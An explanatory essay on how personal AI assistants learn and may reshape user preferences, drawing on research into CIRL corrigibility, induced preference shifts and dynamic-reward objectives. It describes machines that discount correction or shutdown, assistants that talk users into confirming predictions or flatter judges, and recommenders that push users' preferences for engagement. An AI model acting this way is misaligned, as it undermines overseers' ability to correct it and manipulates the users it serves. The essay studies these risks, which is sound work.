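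The test wouldn't help much with Maya's record. If the assistant stores only the length of each answer she picks, it can explain any choice as a preference for brevity or for detail. Its model of her would pass every time, even if she actually wants sources.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a worse case. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which a machine tries to serve a person whose goals it has to learn.) A person repeatedly chooses a better action over a worse one, but the machine's model represents both as the same action, so the machine predicts every choice perfectly and passes the test. When it later acts on its own, it takes the worse action every time. Maya's assistant could do the same if it recorded answers with sources and answers without them both as "brief".

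Carey's main example shows how a faulty machine can discount correction. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. Only the person knows which group they belong to. Nine machines in ten have these values right. The tenth has a sign error, so it calculates 54 where the true value is −50. It takes the risky action whatever the person says, and evidence that the person is in the second group makes that action look better to it. The person therefore gets the −50 outcome 5 per cent of the time. This is a loss of 2.5 on average overall, which outweighs anything the person could gain in the other cases.

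A shutdown command doesn't help if the machine treats it merely as evidence, because the faulty machine still calculates an expected value of 54 for carrying on. If its code instead makes it obey the command unconditionally, the person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it does anything else. The average value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Carey therefore argues that the override should depend on a small piece of code that people can check separately, rather than on the whole model being right. Even that can fail if the machine can gain a little by avoiding situations in which it can receive the command. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* criticises the more optimistic theorems on similar grounds, arguing that they assume a single round, a rational person and feedback that is no burden to give, and that small changes to those assumptions can produce a machine that resists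 correction. None of these assumptions holds for Maya, who uses her assistant for months, sometimes contradicts herself, and finds questions annoying.

A personal assistant should therefore follow some instructions without first checking them against its user model. If Maya says "forget that I like aisle seats", it should remove the note at once and work out the reason for its mistake afterwards. If it counted her words as one more observation, it would be weighing one remark against six flights that favour aisle seats. It should also act immediately on "stop" and "undo that".

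But literal obedience also fails when the instructions are mistaken. The Conversation's *Why robots need to be able to say no* describes a forgetful owner who tells a care robot to wash clothes that have just come out of the washing machine, and a preschooler who orders a daycare robot to throw a ball out of the window. Milli and colleagues add a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual. The owner is wrong about a fact, and the children shouldn't have had control. Maya's assistant could face the second problem if her brother picked up her phone and told the assistant to clear her profile.

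Milli and colleagues expect machines eventually to judge for themselves when to obey, but want them to err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable. How far they should err depends partly on the stakes. The care robot can mention that the clothes look clean and then wash them if the owner insists, since a second wash does little harm. Before an assistant permanently clears a profile, it should check that the person asking is Maya. If she asks for the full version of an answer, the assistant should send it without checking, because at worst she has to scroll past a few paragraphs she didn't want.

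## When the assistant may have caused the change

Maya's assistant also decides which answers she sees, so after a few months it may have caused some of what it has learned about her. This complicates both diagnoses, because a model that was wrong from the start can come to look right, and the assistant may have caused a real change in her preferences.

### How an error disappears from the data

Suppose Maya prefers detailed answers 70 per cent of the time, but the assistant has concluded that she likes brief ones and no longer shows her both versions. It counts every answer as a success unless she objects. At first she objects to half of the answers that are too short, so the assistant measures an error rate of 35 per cent. Her objections never have a lasting effect, and eventually she objects to only one in 25 of those answers. The measured error rate is now about 3 per cent, so the model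 appears to have improved, although 70 per cent of the answers are still too short.

Chatbots rarely get feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset in which fewer than 4 per cent of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contained any, and much of that was as vague as "wrong". Many of the other users were presumably satisfied, but their silence can't show how many. The paper also cites research which found that people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort and the social downsides. Someone whose corrections keep failing has good reason to expect little benefit. *RecalibrateGPT* (2026) surveyed 12 people who used chatbots nearly every day about the corrections they retyped most often. One wrote, "I kept retyping the same constraints because the answer drifted".

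An assistant can also talk someone into confirming its prediction. In *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, Yao (2026) describes an imagined user who is exhausted and tells an assistant several times that they don't want to write a report due the next morning. The assistant treats each refusal as a sign that it needs a better way to get the report written. The user gives in, finishes the report in half an hour, and trusts the assistant more because its prediction came true. Yao offers no data on how often this happens. The prediction would be logged as correct, and the outcome wouldn't reveal that the user had meant the refusals.

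Beliefs can go round in a similar loop. Say Maya remarks that short answers probably suit her. The assistant saves the remark and later tells her that she does best with short answers. She takes this as an independent observation and becomes surer of it, and the assistant then records her new confidence as further evidence. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analyse this double counting with a model in which people and an AI all estimate the same unknown quantity. A trust of 1 means giving the other side's view as much weight as one's own. They prove that the estimates fail to settle on the truth if

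number of users × users' trust in the AI × the AI's trust in users > 1

With 100 users, it is enough for each side's trust in the other to be slightly above 0.1. With a single user, at least one side has to trust the other more than itself. The model is about factual beliefs, so it fits Maya's belief that long answers are full of mistakes better than it fits her taste for brevity.

### Three histories behind a quiet record

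Suppose Maya has stopped objecting to brief answers. Her preference may have changed because she got used to brief answers and now likes them. Or her preference may be the same, and she accepts brief answers only because the assistant stopped offering detailed ones. Or she may have given up correcting the assistant.

| What happened | If she sees both versions again | What the older log may show |
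|---|---|---|
| Her preference moved | She picks the brief one | She used to pick detailed answers when she had the choice |
| Only the options moved | She picks the detailed one | Detailed answers vanished, and she rarely complained |
| She gave up correcting | She picks the detailed one, if she thinks it will count | She complained repeatedly, and nothing changed |

The assistant can fill in the last column only if it has recorded what it offered as well as what she picked. It should also occasionally show her both versions, even when it is confident, and vary their order, because a person who has given up may click on whichever comes first.

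If Maya keeps picking the brief version when she has a real choice, her preference has probably changed. Her choices don't show whether the assistant caused the change. To find out, one would have to know what she would want now if the assistant had behaved differently.

### Estimating what people would have wanted

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to estimate this for systems that choose which items to show people. Their method needs only records of what each user saw and picked:

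1. Train a neural network to infer a user's current preferences from the user's history. A fixed behavioural model, here called the *choice model*, converts those preferences into a prediction of the next pick, and training improves the match with the actual picks.
2. Let a different recommender choose the next set of items, and use the network to simulate what the user would pick.
3. Add the simulated pick to the history and repeat, which gives a path of future preferences under the new recommender.
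4. Compare that path with the one under a recommender that shows items at random. Carroll and colleagues call the changes under random items *natural preference shifts*.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, because checking the estimates requires knowing the true preferences. These users gradually adopted preferences that the available content would satisfy more easily. The researchers also made users with certain preferences choose more predictably, so a recommender could perform better by pushing users towards those preferences.

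The table uses three standards to score the items that users picked. The first two recommenders were optimized only for engagement, one at each step and the other over the long run. The third was also rewarded for items that would have suited users' initial preferences and their natural ones.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
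| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the added credit | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender satisfied users most, but it did so by driving them into one narrow region of preferences, where they picked items that their earlier selves would not have valued at all. A company that measured only current satisfaction would rate this recommender best and miss the change in users' preferences.

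Those figures use the true preferences. When the researchers trained and scored recommenders with their learned model of users, the model still ranked them correctly but overestimated the harmful one. It put the sum of that recommender's three scores at 7.17, while the true sum was 3.36.

The estimates also depend on the choice model, in which a user is more likely to pick an item the better it matches their preferences and the more often it appears among the options. If the log includes the options, the model can therefore separate a change in options from a change in preferences. It doesn't account for users who have stopped caring which item they click, and would count their resigned clicks as evidence of what they like.

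Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with a partly wrong choice model. The estimates stayed close to the best possible ones. Models that were further from the truth predicted picks less well, which would give designers some warning that a model was wrong. But designers would get no such warning about mistakes that don't make predictions worse, and treating a habit as a preference can be one of those mistakes.

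Showing users random items is also an imperfect substitute for having no recommender. The simulated users' preferences drifted with random items too, and a real person without a recommender would ask friends or search for things herself.

### Experiments with real users

With real people, researchers can randomly assign assistants and compare the groups afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two such experiments with 2,582 participants, who wrote about contested issues. Some participants had an assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences, with suggestions the researchers had deliberately biased towards one side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none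 of its suggestions.

Most participants didn't notice the bias or its influence on them, and about three-quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect. So asking Maya is unlikely to settle whether her assistant has influenced her. The survey came right after the writing, though, so it doesn't show how long the new opinions lasted.

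Preferences about AI itself can change too. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people talked for five minutes about an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of the AI group said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of the stranger group. About 68 per cent of the AI group had already preferred an AI before the conversation, so their share hardly rose. In the stranger group, it fell from about 62 per cent. Most of the gap seems to come from people who became more willing to talk to a stranger after doing so.

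Their month-long study with OpenAI gives stronger evidence of a move towards AI. They assigned 981 people to daily ChatGPT conversations on personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked, and asked them before and after whom they would choose to discuss personal issues with.

| Daily conversations | Would choose AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
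| Personal | 31.6 per cent | 43.2 per cent | 82.6 per cent | 72.3 per cent |
| Open-ended | 24.9 per cent | 34.4 per cent | 80.5 per cent | 75.1 per cent |
| Non-personal | 20.2 per cent | 19.0 per cent | 83.1 per cent | 81.6 per cent |

(People could choose both.) The answers are self-reports, and more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled are missing from the analysis. Some of the shift may also reflect changed beliefs about the AI, since people who talked to it in the five-minute experiments found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected.

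None of this shows that an assistant has more influence because it has information about the person. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. For some, the chatbot had a memory of earlier sessions; for others, it had their answers to a long questionnaire; for the rest, it had no information about them. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, at about the same rate in all three groups. Across the groups, they also became more accepting of sharing intimate information with a chatbot (by 0.74 points on average) and of seeking friendship from one (by 0.47). The two personalised groups ended up slightly less approving of seeking advice from chatbots than the third group.

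There was no group without a chatbot, so some of the change the groups shared may come from answering the same questions twice. Even so, testing a memory feature by comparing users who have it with users who don't will miss the assistant's influence if it changes both groups by the same amount.

Over longer periods, personalisation might matter more. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, an experiment with 1,000 people, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) found that participants preferred assistants that shared their opinions and rated them more trustworthy and persuasive. An assistant that learns someone's opinions and echoes them may therefore gain influence over whatever that person hasn't yet decided, though the experiment didn't test this.

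### Which self should the assistant serve?

Even if we knew exactly how an assistant had changed someone, we would still have to decide whether it should follow her earlier wishes or her present ones. This problem arises only if she really has changed. If the user model was wrong from the start, or if she merely gave up correcting it, she has only one set of wishes, and the assistant has been failing to meet them.

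Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice. She has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

To analyse such cases, they extend the standard model of step-by-step decisions, the *Markov decision process*. The standard version has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead to new states, and one fixed reward function that scores each step. In their *dynamic-reward* version, the score R_θ(s, a, s′) also depends on θ, the person's *cognitive state*, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects her judgment. An action can change θ as well as the outside world:

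T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The transition function gives the probability that action a, taken in state s when the person is in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′. An assistant can therefore raise its score either by giving Alice what she wants or by changing what she wants.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose healthy meals are now worth 2 a week to Alice and fast food is worth −5. If she stopped worrying about her health, healthy meals would be worth −3 and fast food 4. Over ten weeks, the assistant can support her healthy eating, which leaves her preferences as they are. Or it can order fast food every week and soothe her worries in the first week, which changes her preferences from the second week on.

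| Whose judgment counts | Support healthy eating | Soothe her and order fast food |
|---|---|---|
| Alice at the start (*initial reward*) | 20 | −50 |
| Alice at each moment (*real-time reward*) | 20 | 31 |
| Alice at the end (*final reward*) | 20 | 40 |

Serving the Alice of each moment rewards the assistant for changing her, even though it seems to respect her wishes. She dislikes the first week, but the nine contented weeks that follow outweigh it. Serving the final Alice rewards the change even more, because she also approves of the first week in retrospect. Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems come close to both objectives. Recommenders trained on long-run clicks add up users' reactions as they occur. Chatbots often learn from people who judge an answer after reading it, so a chatbot can score well by flattering the judge or hiding information.

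Serving the initial Alice removes that incentive, but it also holds her to preferences she may no longer have. Suppose she recovers after the first week, stops worrying without any help from the assistant, and wants fast food. An assistant that serves her initial self would keep refusing for nine weeks, each worth −3 to Alice as she is then. It would also have reason to bring her old worries back if it could.

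An assistant that pursues a person's initial objective can even make them less like the person they were at the start. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, and he is unhappy from then on.

### Five more objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare these three objectives with five others:

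| Objective | What it asks of the assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Serve the selves she would have had without it | It can't help her do better than she would have alone, and unwanted influence remains possible |
| Constrained real-time | Serve each present self, but leave the course of her preferences unchanged | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Myopic | Serve the present self and ignore everything after the next step | It allows influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
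| Privileged | Serve one self that somebody has declared the right one | Somebody has to choose, and Derek's problem can recur |
| ParetoUD | Act only in ways that every self she could become finds at least as good as inaction, and choose an option that can't be improved for one self without harming another | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Alice's case shows how restrictive ParetoUD is. Suppose both selves value inaction at 0. Ten weeks of healthy meals are worth 20 to the worried Alice and −30 to the changed one, while ten weeks of fast food are worth −50 to the worried Alice and 40 to the changed one. Each plan is worse than inaction for one of her selves, so the assistant may not carry out either.

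The paper concludes that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. More data about Alice wouldn't help, because the analysis already assumes complete knowledge of her reward functions and how they change.

The mathematics also can't distinguish bad influence from good. In another of their examples, an assistant can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He objects strongly at first and is delighted afterwards, so the real-time objective favours converting him if there are at least three steps. They point out that a different story with the same structure can make the influence seem welcome. The numbers could be exactly the same for a teacher who gets a reluctant child to love reading.

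They are still cautiously optimistic, since people help each other acceptably without a theory of what to do when someone changes. That is fair, but friends rarely have a financial interest in what we come to want, and they don't talk to millions of people at once.

### The present person and her earlier commitments

The best reason to defer to the present Alice is that she has to live with the decision. She also knows what has happened since she made her request. For example, her doctor may have told her she has recovered. If the assistant overrules her, it relies on a user model that may be wrong.

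One objection to deference is that it lets an assistant benefit from its own influence. If the assistant talked Alice out of her worries, it is partly responsible for her request for fast food. It can still order the meal, but its developers can decline to count her satisfaction as a success in training. Alice then keeps control of her dinner, and the assistant has less to gain from changing her. To do this properly, the developers would need to know how much of her satisfaction the assistant had produced. That again requires estimates of natural shifts, which depend on a correct choice model.

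The case for following Alice's earlier instruction is stronger than it would be for an ordinary preference, because she foresaw that she would ask for unhealthy food and told the assistant to refuse. Ulysses did the same when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. If any later request could cancel such an instruction, it would have no effect. Maya's old preference for brief answers doesn't have that authority, because she never asked anyone to hold her to it.

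On the other hand, Alice foresaw cravings but probably didn't foresee recovering. A commitment with no end also gives the most power over her future to her earlier self, who knew the least about it. The assistant can avoid much of this conflict by asking, when she makes the request, how she wants to be able to cancel it. She might choose a one-day delay, which would outlast most cravings and hardly matter if she had changed her mind for good.

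If she set no terms, the assistant should rely heavily on the diagnosis. Suppose she asks for fast food only late on tiring evenings and still plans healthy meals every Sunday. Her requests then depend on the situation rather than the date, which suggests that her preference is the same and she sometimes gives in to temptation. She asked the assistant to guard against this, so it should decline, at least for that evening. But if she has also planned differently every Sunday for a month, she has probably changed, and the assistant should do as she asks.

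If the assistant helped cause that change, it should tell her so before it orders. It might say that it has spent weeks reassuring her about her health, and remind her why she asked for its help. If she still wants the burger, the assistant should order it.
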